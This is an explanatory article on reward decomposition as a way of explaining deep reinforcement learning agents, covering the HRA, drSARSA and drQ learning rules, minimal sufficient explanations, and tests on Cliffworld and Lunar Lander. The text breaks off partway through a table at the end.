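# Reward decomposition as an explanation of deep reinforcement learning agents, and its limits beyond Q-learning

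## Rewards, action values and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent stores what it has learned in neural networks, and people cannot read the reasons for an action from the networks' weights. Reward decomposition is a method for explaining such an agent's choices when its reward function is a sum, as many are. For example, the designer of a driving agent may add a reward for speed to a penalty for crashing, and the agent ordinarily receives only the total. Reward decomposition keeps the terms separate and predicts how much each will contribute to future reward after each possible action. A person can then see that braking scored higher because of the crash penalty, even though it reduced the expected reward for speed.

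Reward decomposition was developed mainly for Q-learning, a family of algorithms whose agents choose actions by comparing action values, which are predictions of future reward. Many current agents do not choose actions this way, so the explanation does not apply to them without changes.

### A lander and its rewards

Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a standard test environment, simulates a small rocket that must land on a pad. At each step the agent observes a state, which consists of eight numbers: the rocket's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle, its angular velocity, and a yes-or-no value for whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. The agent then takes one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, fire the right orientation engine, or do nothing. The environment returns a new state and a reward.

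That reward has several sources, called reward components. *MO-Lunar-Lander*, MO-Gymnasium's version of the environment, reports four separately: 100 points for a safe landing or minus 100 for a crash, the fuel cost of the main engine, the fuel cost of the side engines, and a shaping reward. The shaping reward is given continually for progress, so the agent has something to learn from before it has ever landed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) splits the shaping reward further, into components for a stable angle, leg contact, closeness to the pad and excessive speed.

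A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may name one action for each state, or it may give each action a probability, written π(a|s). The aim of learning is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all later rewards, discounted by how far off they are:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Juozapaitis and colleagues set it to 0.99. At that value, a landing bonus of 100 points adds about 60 points to the return if it is 50 steps away and about 13 if it is 200 steps away, while the penalty for fuel burned now counts in full.

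The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The first action can be any action, but the policy determines every later one, so an action value always depends on the policy. For example, cutting the engine at low altitude has a higher value when followed by a good policy than by a poor one.

The state value, V(s), is the return to expect from a state before any action is fixed. It is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action:

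V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

Suppose that in some state the policy fires the main engine with probability 0.7 and does nothing with probability 0.3, and that these actions have values of 60 and 40. The state value is the policy's average over the two actions, which is 54. An action's advantage is its value minus the state value, so firing the engine has an advantage of 6 and doing nothing has an advantage of −14.

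### Three kinds of agent

A Q-learning agent learns action values and uses them directly to choose actions. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves its estimate Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A deep Q-network (DQN) does this with a neural network, which for the lander takes in the eight state numbers and puts out four action values. The trained agent takes the greedy action, the one with the highest value. During training it must also try actions that look worse, because some of them may turn out to be better. The agents that Juozapaitis and colleagues trained chose a random action with a probability that fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and then stayed at 0.1.

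A pure policy-gradient agent has no action values. Its network turns the state into a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, set out the basic algorithm, REINFORCE. The agent acts, observes the reward that follows, and shifts the network's weights θ in proportion to

(G − v) ∇ ln π(a|s)

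where the gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely. Actions that did better than the baseline v gain probability and the others lose it. The baseline is usually the average result so far. Because it does not depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged while centring the results around zero.

Single returns are noisy, since one lucky gust-free descent can make a poor action look good. Actor-critic methods address this with a second learned function. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy network as the actor and a learned value function as the critic, which replaces the unknown action value in the update. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, trains a critic that predicts action values. Shah and colleagues point out that proximal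 policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, learns only state values as a baseline.

In both algorithms, the agent chooses actions with its policy network. The critic shapes that network during training, but removing the critic afterward would not change the agent's actions. A Q-learning agent, however, needs its action values because it has no other way to choose actions. Most of the difficulty in applying reward decomposition to other agents comes from this difference.

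Learning methods can also be on-policy, meaning they learn about the same policy that gathers the data, or off-policy, meaning they can learn about one policy from data that another produced. Sarsa is an on-policy relative of Q-learning with a small technical change. Its target uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes, including random ones, while Q-learning uses the value of the best next action. The resulting values can differ noticeably near the ground. If one action in ten is random, only Sarsa's values include the crashes that those random actions will cause. People normally switch off the random actions after training, so a reader of an explanation needs to know whether its numbers describe the policy with random actions or the one without them.

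PPO is nearly on-policy. It updates several times on freshly gathered experience, then discards it and gathers more. SAC is off-policy and reuses old experience stored in a replay buffer. When Vernade and colleagues trained SAC to make a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run, the buffer held up to 100,000 transitions and each update used a typical batch size of 256.

Actions can be discrete or continuous. The lander's four commands are discrete, so the agent picks one from a short list. Gymnasium also provides a continuous version, in which the agent sets the engines with real numbers. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) used this version in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, their work on splitting the critic of an actor-critic agent. With continuous actions there is no list of values to compare, so the agent would have to search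 for the best one. A policy network avoids this search. It typically outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the action, and the agent samples from the resulting bell curve and squeezes the result into the permitted range.

This convenience partly explains why policy-gradient methods are so widely used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists robotics, games and control as the typical uses of PPO, and describes a variant that trains language models on human preferences. For language models that learn to reason, it points to methods in the style of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which often have no critic. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and takes its baseline from the group. According to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), the most common reinforcement learning algorithms in the later training of language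 models are all policy-gradient methods. Shah and colleagues mention fusion plasma, autonomous vehicles and drinking water treatment as candidates for reinforcement learning, but describe real deployments as much rarer than work in games and simulators.

### Why one number does not explain a choice

A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, so the only explanation available from its Q-function is that this value was higher than the others. In an example from MacGlashan and colleagues' slides on their method, the chosen action had a predicted value of 243.74839, and the alternative had 239.25245.

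Very different situations could produce this gap of about 4.5 points. Suppose the lander fired its main engine when it could have done nothing. Firing may have improved the crash component by 20 points and lost 15.5 points for fuel. With a crash penalty of 100 and ignoring discounting, a 20-point improvement means that firing lowered the crash risk by 20 percentage points, so the lander was in real danger. Alternatively, the crash component may have been the same for both actions, with firing gaining 6 points for closeness to the pad and losing 1.5 for fuel. An engineer would want to investigate the first case but could ignore the second.

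Juozapaitis and colleagues make the same point with a racing game, in which an agent may swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and the value of swerving does not show which. They also cite a well-known agent for the video game Dota 2, whose reward function added up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. The designers specified these terms separately, and training then merged them. Decomposition separates them again by splitting Q(s, a) into component values Q_c(s, a), one for each reward component c, which add up to Q(s, a).

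The output of a policy network is no more informative. A probability of 0.7 for the main engine means the agent will fire it 70% of the time in that state, but doesn't show which rewards or penalties depend on that choice.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanation

Research on explaining agents commonly distinguishes post-hoc explanations from built-in, or intrinsic, ones. A post-hoc explanation explains an agent after training, without changing how it learned. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input image that most affect the chosen action, are a common example, and researchers can compute many of them for a trained network. A built-in explanation depends on how the agent was made.

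Reward decomposition in its 2019 form has to be built into the agent before training. The environment must report a list of rewards instead of their sum. The agent needs an action value for each reward component, and the learning rule has to update each of them. The method therefore can't be applied to an agent that has already been trained on the total reward alone. For this reason, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) classify it as intrinsic in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They consider this an advantage because the component values are part of the agent's decision, whereas a saliency map may not reflect how the agent decides.

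The method is nevertheless often grouped with post-hoc techniques. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain. It places reward decomposition among the explanations of single actions, along with saliency maps and two general tools, LIME and SHAP, that score each input feature by its effect on the output. This grouping is reasonable for a reader who wants to know why an agent did something, but it can mislead one who is looking for a tool to apply to an agent that is already trained.

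"Built-in" also has a stricter sense. Saulières reserves "intrinsic" for policies that people can interpret by design, such as a set of rules. A decomposed deep Q-network does not meet that standard, because the networks that compute its component values are as opaque as before. The agent uses those values directly to choose actions, so they show which rewards decided the choice, but a person who sees a large predicted crash penalty cannot tell what in the state led to it.

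### From dividing labour to explaining choices

Researchers split rewards for well over a decade before anyone used the split to explain an agent. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to build a complex agent out of simple ones. Each subagent has its own reward function and learning process, and sends its Q-values to a central arbitrator, which adds them up and picks the action with the highest sum. The agent reaches a globally optimal policy if all the subagents learn by Sarsa, but generally not if each runs Q-learning on its own reward, because each then calculates its Q-values as if it alone will choose all future actions. For example, a subagent responsible for the lander's fuel would calculate its Q-values as if the engines will stay off.

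van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, accepted this defect in exchange for easier learning. Their architecture, HRA, trains each component value as if its own reward were the only goal. In one test an agent had to collect five fruits on a grid with ten possible fruit locations. With one component per location, HRA clearly outperformed a DQN that used the same network, and on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man it scored above human level. A reward function can be split in infinitely many ways, and these researchers looked for splits in which each part depends on only a few features of the state. Whether the parts would mean anything to a person was not a consideration.

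*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) uses decomposition mainly to explain an agent's choices. It deals with programs in which the programmer leaves some choices to reinforcement learning and can label each reward with a type. Its example is another fruit-collecting grid, with lightning that can kill the agent. In one state, the ordinary Q-values showed that moving right was best, but not which fruit the agent was heading for or whether it was avoiding lightning. Dividing the reward into nine types, eight for fruits and one for lightning, revealed the reasons. When moving right was compared with moving left, a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed all the drawbacks, which totalled about 0.12.

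Erwig and colleagues noticed that their problem was formally the same as the one Russell and Zimdars had solved, with reward types in place of subagents, so they adopted the Sarsa rule. They also introduced the two forms of explanation that later work has kept. The reward difference explanation (RDX) lists the differences between two actions component by component, and the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) reduces that list to the fewest reasons that are enough to justify the preference. The name and basic idea of the MSX came from 2009 work by Khan and colleagues on planning with a known model of the environment. In the fruit grid, one reward type was enough to justify the preference in the vast majority of comparisons. This is encouraging, although a small grid with fixed fruit locations is a mild test of how short explanations can be.

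A year later Juozapaitis and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, applied the idea to standard reinforcement learning environments, among them the lander. They found the existing learning rules unsuitable for explanation, because the components that HRA learns do not describe what the combined agent will do, and those learned by Sarsa describe the agent while it is still exploring at random. They therefore proposed drQ, a decomposed form of Q-learning adapted from work on cooperating agents, and proved that in the table-based case its component values converge to those of the optimal policy.

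## How component values are learned and turned into explanations

Component values can explain an agent's choice only if they add up to the action values the agent compares and reflect what the agent will do after the action. The first condition follows from simple algebra. The second depends on the learning rule, and the three established rules, HRA, drSARSA and drQ, give different component values for the same situation.

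### Why the components add up

The reward at each step is a sum of components, R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a). Take any policy π and hold it fixed. The component value Q_c(s, a) is then the discounted amount of component c that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The total action value splits as follows:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t)]

= E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_c R_c(s_t, a_t)]

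= Σ_c E[Σ_t γ^t R_c(s_t, a_t)]

= Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The step from the second line to the third uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This holds even when the terms depend on one another, as the lander's fuel use and crashes do.

MacGlashan and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, with a weight on each component. A component may be any function of the state and action, but the total must be a weighted sum of the components. A reward that multiplied speed by safety would not split in this way. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) add in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that all components must share one discount factor.

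The identity holds for good policies, bad policies and random ones, as long as every component value refers to the same policy. A small example shows why this matters. An agent is in a state with three possible actions. It can leave through an exit with gold, worth 10 points, leave through an exit with treasure, worth 15, or stay where it is and receive nothing. Either exit ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. The value of staying for one step depends on what the agent does next:

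| Policy after staying once | Gold component | Treasure component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the gold exit | 9.90 | 0 | 9.90 |
| Always take the treasure exit | 0 | 14.85 | 14.85 |
| Choose among the three actions at random | about 4.9 | about 7.4 | about 12.3 |

The component values in each row add up to that row's total value. Adding the gold value from one row to the treasure value from another does not give the value of any policy. For example, 9.90 and 14.85 add up to 24.75, but the agent can never collect both rewards because the episode ends when it takes either exit.

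Because the weights are outside the expectations, a designer can recompute the value of an existing policy under different weights without retraining anything. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the result applies only to that policy and cannot be used to predict what an agent retrained with the new weights would do.

### Three update rules

HRA, drSARSA and drQ all update every component after every step, and in their table-based form they use the same formula:

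Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, r_c is the reward just received for component c, and s′ is the next state. The rules differ only in the next action a′ that they put into the target, the part in square brackets:

- HRA uses the action that is best for component c alone, so a′ can be different for each component.
- drSARSA uses the action that the agent takes next, including any random exploration.
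- drQ uses the action with the highest total, Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′), and applies it to every component.

In the example, the exits have the same values under all three rules, 10 and 15, because nothing follows them. The values of staying differ:

| Rule | Gold component | Treasure component | Total | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9.90 | 14.85 | 24.75 | Stay |
| drSARSA, exploration rate 0.1 | 0.34 | 14.33 | 14.67 | Treasure exit |
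| drQ | 0 | 14.85 | 14.85 | Treasure exit |

HRA calculates the gold component as if the agent will take the gold exit next, and the treasure component as if it will take the treasure exit. The total for staying, 24.75, exceeds the value of either exit, so the agent stays. At the next step it faces the same values and stays again. More training does not correct the error, because the targets don't depend on what the combined agent does next.

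Laroche and colleagues analyse this error in general terms. HRA adds up the maximum of each component, when it should take the maximum of their sum. The sum of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, and it is larger whenever the components favour different actions. For two exits with rewards r₁ and r₂, they show that the agent stays forever if the discount factor exceeds both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). With rewards of 10 and 15, these thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent never leaves if the discount factor is above 0.6.

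They call such a state an attractor, and it can occur without an explicit "stay" action. In another example, the agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it. Each open move brings it closer to one fruit and takes it further from the other two. Walking into the wall has an HRA value of 3γ², and each open move has a value of γ + 2γ³, so for any discount factor between 0.5 and 1 the agent keeps walking into the wall. Laroche and colleagues also saw this in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the centre of the maze and waited there until a ghost came close. A factor of 0.4 removed the problem, but at that value a fruit ten steps away counts for about one ten-thousandth of its reward.

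drSARSA avoids this error because all its components refer to one policy, the one that the agent follows during training. In the example, this policy picks an action at random one time in ten. It therefore takes the gold exit with probability 1/30, stays with probability 1/30, and takes the treasure exit otherwise. The gold component of staying, G, satisfies G = 0.99 × (10/30 + G/30), which gives about 0.34.

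That number is correct for the exploring agent, but the greedy agent that people use after training never takes the gold exit. If a user asks why the agent takes the treasure exit instead of staying, the explanation from drSARSA is a gain of 0.67 in treasure and a loss of 0.34 in gold. The correct explanation for the greedy agent is a gain of 0.15 in treasure and no change in gold.

A lower exploration rate would shrink the error, but Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that the agent must try alternative actions reasonably often to learn their values accurately. An explanation needs those values because it compares the chosen action with the alternatives. drSARSA is still the right choice for an agent that will keep exploring when people use it, since its component values then describe the policy in use.

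drQ is off-policy, so the agent can explore as much as it needs to, while the target always assumes that it will take the greedy action next. In the example that action is the treasure exit, so staying has a gold component of 0.

drQ also learns the same totals as ordinary Q-learning. In the first version of their work, Laroche and colleagues prove this by adding up the component updates. The rewards r_c sum to r, and because all the components use the same next action, their values in the next state sum to max Q(s′, a′), which gives the ordinary Q-learning update. A table-based drQ agent therefore makes the same choices as an undecomposed agent with the same starting values and experience, though the explanation takes some extra memory and computation.

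The proof requires every component to receive the full state. A component that receives only a few features, such as the positions of the agent and one fruit, doesn't have enough information to determine which action will have the highest total value in the next state. Laroche and colleagues therefore have no convergence guarantee for this case, but their version of the drQ rule, which they call "empathic planning", still learned a nearly optimal policy in Pac-Boy.

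van Seijen and colleagues also tried a different target for HRA, in which every component assumes that all later actions will be random. These component values do add up, because they all refer to the random policy. In the example, staying is worth about 12.3, so the agent correctly takes the treasure exit. This target even gave HRA its best results in the fruit-collecting test described earlier. It is a poor basis for explanations, however, because it describes a policy that nobody intends to use. It also makes an agent too cautious near danger: Laroche and colleagues note that such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge, since a random walker would probably fall off.

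### The same rules with neural networks

A table needs one entry for every combination of state, action and component, which is impossible for an environment like the lander, whose state consists mostly of real numbers. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore extended drQ to neural networks. Their version, drDQN, follows the usual DQN procedure. It stores experience in a replay memory, draws a small batch of past transitions from it, and adjusts the weights θ_c of each component's network to reduce the loss

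L(θ_c) = Σ_i [y_c,i − Q_c(s_i, a_i; θ_c)]²

For a transition that ends the episode, the target y_c,i is simply the component reward r_c,i. For any other transition it is

y_c,i = r_c,i + γ Q_c(s′_i, a⁺_i; θ′_c)

where a⁺_i is the action that maximises Σ_c Q_c(s′_i, a′; θ′_c). The weights θ′_c belong to a target network, an older copy of the weights that the algorithm refreshes from time to time. Without it, the targets would shift with every update. The networks for different components may share their early layers.

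The deep versions of the other two rules change only the action a⁺_i. HRA picks the best action for each component separately. For drSARSA, the researchers drew an action from the current exploring policy in state s′_i, to imitate on-policy learning while training on stored data. In their experience, this worked at least as well as a conventional Sarsa implementation that learned only from the current trajectory.

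### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that table-based drQ converges with probability 1 to the optimal policy's component values, under the standard conditions for Q-learning. The agent must update every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates must satisfy Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞. The first condition on the learning rates lets the estimates move as far as they need to, and the second makes the effect of random noise shrink to zero. A learning rate of 1/n at the nth update meets both, while a constant rate of 0.1 fails the second.

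The total was already known to converge because it follows ordinary Q-learning. The standard proof relies on a contraction, meaning that each round of updates, on average, reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. This works because the error in the maximum action value is never larger than the largest error among the action values.

The components lack this property early in training. Suppose a drQ agent has discovered the gold exit but has not yet tried the treasure exit. The gold exit is its greedy action, so the gold component of staying rises from 0 towards 9.9. The correct value is 0, so these updates increase the error. Once the agent learns that the treasure exit is better, its greedy action switches, the target for the gold component drops to 0, and the agent has to unlearn the earlier value. A tiny change in the totals can therefore cause a large change in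 a component's target.

The proof avoids this problem by showing that, after a finite number of updates, the totals are accurate enough for the greedy actions to stay the same. From then on, drQ evaluates one fixed policy, and each component update is a contraction that leaves only the correct values unchanged. The theorem does not give the number of updates needed, which depends largely on the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In the example, the gap is 15 − 14.85 = 0.15, so the greedy action is certain to be right once all the totals are within 0.075 of their true values.

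This argument fails when two actions are equally good. Suppose both exits are worth 10 points on average, with some random variation. Staying is worth 9.9 whichever exit the agent takes next, but that 9.9 is all gold or all treasure depending on the exit. The agent's estimates for the two exits can keep overtaking each other indefinitely. The total for staying converges to 9.9, while its gold component is pulled towards 9.9 at some times and 0 at others.

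The theorem as stated does not rule out ties between actions, but it refers to "the" optimal policy. With ties, there may be several optimal policies with different component values. The theorem therefore requires either a unique best action in every state or tied actions with the same component values.

Recent work on related problems supports this reading. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) proves that agents trained to reach a goal eventually have exactly optimal greedy policies, even if they break ties arbitrarily. That result concerns the total value, which ties do not affect. *Learning to Control Coupled-Dynamics Environments with Joint Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which whole distributions of returns must converge. It fixes a rule for breaking ties and still assumes a unique optimal action in every state, so that the greedy policy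 eventually stops changing.

Exact ties may be rare in practice, but near-ties raise a similar problem. If the gold exit gave 14.9 points and the treasure exit 15, an agent that chose the gold exit would lose only 0.1 points. But an estimation error slightly above 0.1 could change the explanation from one based on treasure to one based on gold.

The theorem does not cover neural networks. A network can't adjust the value of one state without affecting others, and even ordinary Q-learning loses its guarantee when it stores values in adjustable parameters instead of a table. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) proves that convergence cannot be guaranteed in general for such agents, including those that explore by taking random actions at a fixed rate. In drDQN, errors in different components can also cancel. If the gold component is 3 points too high and the treasure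 component 3 points too low, the total is exact and the agent behaves perfectly, but the explanation is wrong. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the component values are accurate, so researchers have to check them separately.

### From component values to reasons

For an agent that prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in state s, the reward difference explanation (RDX) lists the differences

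Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

with one entry for each component. A positive entry is a reason for a₁ and a negative entry is a reason against it. Because component values add up, the entries sum exactly to the agent's preference, Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂). Juozapaitis and colleagues show the list as a bar chart.

The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens this list. Suppose that five components have differences of +8, +5, +1, −4 and −6, so that a₁ is ahead by 4 points overall. The calculation has four steps:

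1. Add up the reasons against a₁. The total disadvantage is 4 + 6 = 10.
2. Find the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum exceeds the disadvantage. The 8 alone is not enough, but 8 + 5 = 13 is. The positive set is {8, 5}.
3. Remove the smallest reason from that set. What remains, 8, is the just-insufficient advantage.
4. Find the smallest set of negative reasons whose total exceeds the just-insufficient advantage. The 6 alone is not enough, but 6 + 4 = 10 is. The negative set is {6, 4}.

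The positive set proves that a₁ is better. The negative set shows why both positive reasons are necessary for the proof, because without the 5, the remaining 8 points could not outweigh drawbacks of 10. A program can find the positive set quickly by adding reasons from the largest down until the sum is high enough. If several sets of the same size are sufficient, the definition selects the one with the largest sum and breaks any remaining ties using a fixed ordering of the components.

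In this case the MSX leaves out only the +1, so it simplifies little. It simplifies more when one reason dominates. If the +8 were +12, that reason alone would exceed the disadvantage of 10. The just-insufficient advantage would then be 0, a single drawback would exceed it, and the explanation would shrink to +12 against −6. A long MSX therefore means that no small group of reasons determines the choice.

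The definition is slightly inconsistent when a₁ is better on every component. Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are then empty, which signals that a₁ has no drawback by the agent's estimates. But their formula requires the positive reasons to add up to more than the disadvantage, which is 0 here. The empty set also sums to 0, so it fails this test, and the formula would keep the largest positive reason. It would also call for negative reasons where none exist. Software that computes the MSX should treat this case separately, and its users need to know what an empty explanation means.

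*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) had used a definition stricter in two ways. The explanation has to prove that the recommended action beats every other action, not just one alternative. It also has to hold in the worst case, so any term it leaves out counts at the lowest possible reward. The set {8, 5} might not meet this standard. If one of the omitted components were a crash penalty that could reach −100, the explanation would have to include it.

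Khan and colleagues worked on planning problems. Each term in their explanations combines a reward with how often the plan is expected to produce it, for example how often a student will complete a degree requirement. They tested the method on a system that recommended university courses using a model based on the records of 14,000 students, and on another that guided people with dementia through washing their hands.

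Of 182 explanations for course recommendations, 134 needed only one of four possible terms and 48 needed two. The 382 handwashing explanations needed two to six of 19 possible terms, about three on average. Even the strict definition can therefore give short explanations, at least in problems of this size.

Juozapaitis and colleagues dropped the worst-case assumption because the agent does not make it. A Q-learning agent compares its predicted values, including drawbacks, so an explanation of its choice should use the same values. Their explanations are therefore shorter and show the drawbacks, which those of Khan and colleagues leave out. However, they prove less, because an MSX only justifies preferring one action to another given the agent's predictions. It does not show that the preferred action is the best available or that the predictions are right.

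### The split is not unique

The total reward does not determine how it should be divided into components. Adding any function f(s, a) to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the total reward unchanged at every step, so the overall action values and the optimal policy also stay the same. However, the expected discounted sum of f is added to the first component's value and subtracted from the second's. Wherever that sum differs between two actions, the bars in the explanation change.

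In the example, someone might relabel 10 of the treasure chest's 15 points as gold because the chest is partly filled with gold. The agent still takes the treasure exit. Under the original labels, choosing it over the gold exit meant gaining 15 points of treasure and losing 10 of gold, but under the new labels it means gaining 5 points of treasure with no change in gold. The relabeling removes the trade-off from the explanation, although the agent and its environment are the same.

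The effect on an MSX can be just as large. In the list of +8, +5, +1, −4 and −6, moving 6 points from the first component to the last gives +2, +5, +1, −4 and 0, and the overall preference is still 4 points. The explanation is now +5 against −4, and it no longer includes the first component, which was previously the most important reason.

Moving even a constant reward from one component to another can change the explanation. If one point per step moves from treasure to gold, the comparison between taking the treasure exit and staying for one more step changes from +0.15 for treasure to +1.14 for treasure and −0.99 for gold. This happens because staying makes the episode one step longer and so collects the relabelled point once more. Khan and colleagues proved that their own explanations do not change when a designer adds a constant to the rewards or multiplies them by a positive number,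 but their proof does not cover moving reward between components.

Relabelling leaves behaviour unchanged only if the learning rule keeps the total correct, as table-based drQ does. It can change how an HRA agent behaves. If 10 of the treasure chest's points are relabelled as gold, the treasure exit is a best action for both components. HRA's value for staying is then 9.90 + 4.95 = 14.85, which is less than the 15 for leaving, so the agent that used to stay forever now leaves.

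The bars are therefore correct only for a particular set of definitions. They can reasonably be used to explain the agent's choices if the definitions are meaningful to the reader, such as fuel burned or a crash, and the reader can look them up. However, two accurate charts for the same agent can look quite different, and a designer could, deliberately or not, choose labels that make the agent's choices appear to have no drawbacks.

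Some researchers have tried to learn the split automatically. Two methods from 2019 searched for component rewards that led to clearly different policies. One needed an environment that could be reset to any state, and the other could split rewards only for experience generated by its own policy. *RD2* (2020), by Lin, Yang and colleagues, instead considers which features of the state each component depends on. It aims to rule out useless splits, such as two equal halves, or the full reward plus some function f in one component and −f in the other. It favours components that each depend on as little information as possible, and requires each to use some information that the others do not.

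One test of RD2 used a small grid in which the agent gains 2 points for finding a treasure and loses 2 for running into a monster. RD2 was given only the total reward, but it learned to separate the two sources. When the agent found the treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the total was 0, and RD2 split it into 1.92 and −1.84. In the Atari game UpNDown, it assigned the reward for jumping on a car to one component and the reward for hitting a flag to another.

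RD2, like HRA, was designed to speed up learning. It favors components that depend on few features, which narrows the choice of splits, but the researchers chose this rule, and a different one could give different components. The components are also unnamed, so a person would have to work out what each one responds to before using them in an explanation. A designer who writes the reward function as a sum already knows this.

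## Tests on Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared drDQN with the deep versions of HRA and drSARSA in two environments, Cliffworld and Lunar Lander. Cliffworld is a grid small enough that they could calculate the correct component values and measure the error in the learned ones, which they had not done in their 2018 work on the fruit grid. They had no exact values for Lunar Lander and instead looked through the agents' explanations and reported what they noticed, so the evidence for accuracy comes only from Cliffworld.

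For both tests they used an interface they had built. It works with environments in the OpenAI Gym format, extended with a channel for the component rewards. The user loads one or more trained agents and a recorded episode, steps through the episode, and sees each agent's total and component values, along with the RDX and MSX for any two actions.

### Cliffworld

A cell in Cliffworld can contain a cliff, a monster, gold bars or a treasure chest, and the reward has one component for each. The agent loses 10 points for entering a cliff cell and gains 10 for reaching the gold. Of the two chests, the full one in the lower part of the map is worth 15 points and the empty one higher up is worth 1. The penalty for the monster is 20 points in the text of Juozapaitis and colleagues but 2 in a figure caption. This discrepancy doesn't affect the accuracy test as long as the agents and the exact calculation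 used the same number.

The agent moves north, east, south or west, and a move into the edge of the grid has no effect. The episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, a monster or a chest. It continues after the agent collects gold, which lies among the cliffs. The best policy is to walk around and along a range of cliffs to the full chest while avoiding the monster. The published results are for a version in which every move succeeds, and the researchers report similar results when moves don't always succeed.

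Each component had its own linear network with four outputs, one per action. The input was a "one-hot" list, which contains a 1 for the agent's current cell and a 0 for every other cell. Multiplying this list by the network's weights picks out the four weights for the current cell, so the network is in effect a table. Cliffworld therefore tests the learning rules and their implementation, but reveals little about networks that have to generalise from one state to another.

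The researchers trained each network with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's updates based on its recent gradients, at an initial learning rate of 0.01. They trained every agent five times and played ten test games at each point on the learning curve. drDQN and the deep version of drSARSA learned the optimal policy, but HRA did not.

### Comparing learned values with exact ones

To measure accuracy, the researchers took the agent's greedy policy at various points in training. They used the known map to calculate that policy's exact component values, applying the update formula repeatedly without sampling. They then averaged the absolute difference between these values and the learned ones.

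The comparison uses the agent's current policy, so even a bad agent can do well if it correctly predicts its own poor results. HRA failed this test too, as expected from its learning rule. Its values stayed far from the exact ones, while those of drDQN and drSARSA ended up almost equal to them.

The good result for drSARSA is harder to explain. Its component values should describe an agent that still explores, but they were compared with those of the greedy policy. At an exploration rate of 0.1, an agent walking beside a cliff steps into it by accident with probability 0.025. Each step beside a cliff should therefore lower the cliff component by 0.25 points and the treasure component by up to 0.38, because falling also forfeits the chest. Over a few steps the error would reach a point or more, although the average over all cells and actions could be much smaller. An error of this size may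 be barely visible on a graph that also shows HRA's larger error.

Juozapaitis and colleagues write that their experiments show drSARSA producing counter-intuitive explanations, but neither of their case studies contains an example. They show component values for only one cell, where drSARSA's values were qualitatively identical to drDQN's. The argument for preferring drQ to drSARSA is sound in theory, but the experiment supports only the claim that both are better than HRA.

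### The agent at the wall

Cell (3,4) is at the edge of the grid, directly below the full chest, so the correct move is up. The HRA agent instead kept moving right into the wall until the episode ended.

Its component values showed why. HRA's predictions for treasure were similar to drDQN's, but it also predicted a gold reward for the three moves that do not end the episode. This is the same error as in the two-exit example. Hitting the wall delays the treasure slightly but seems to keep the gold within reach.

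The total values would have shown only that the agent overrated the wall. The components also showed that the excess came from gold, which pointed to the learning rule as the cause. The chart was useful even though its numbers were wrong, because the agent used those numbers to choose its move.

### A second implementation

Lemos (2022) reimplemented drDQN and drSARSA in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*. This version of Cliffworld had 20 cells, random starting positions and two more reward components, a coin worth 4 points and a time penalty of 2 points per step. Over five runs of 2,000 episodes each, drDQN settled on the optimal policy after about 500 episodes and drSARSA after about 1,400. Lemos cautions that the difference in speed might depend on the environment.

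Lemos also found that small errors could spoil an explanation. In one cell, the agent chose between moving right, towards the coin, and moving down, towards gold that led on to a cliff. Ignoring discounting, the correct values are:

| Component | Move right | Move down | Difference |
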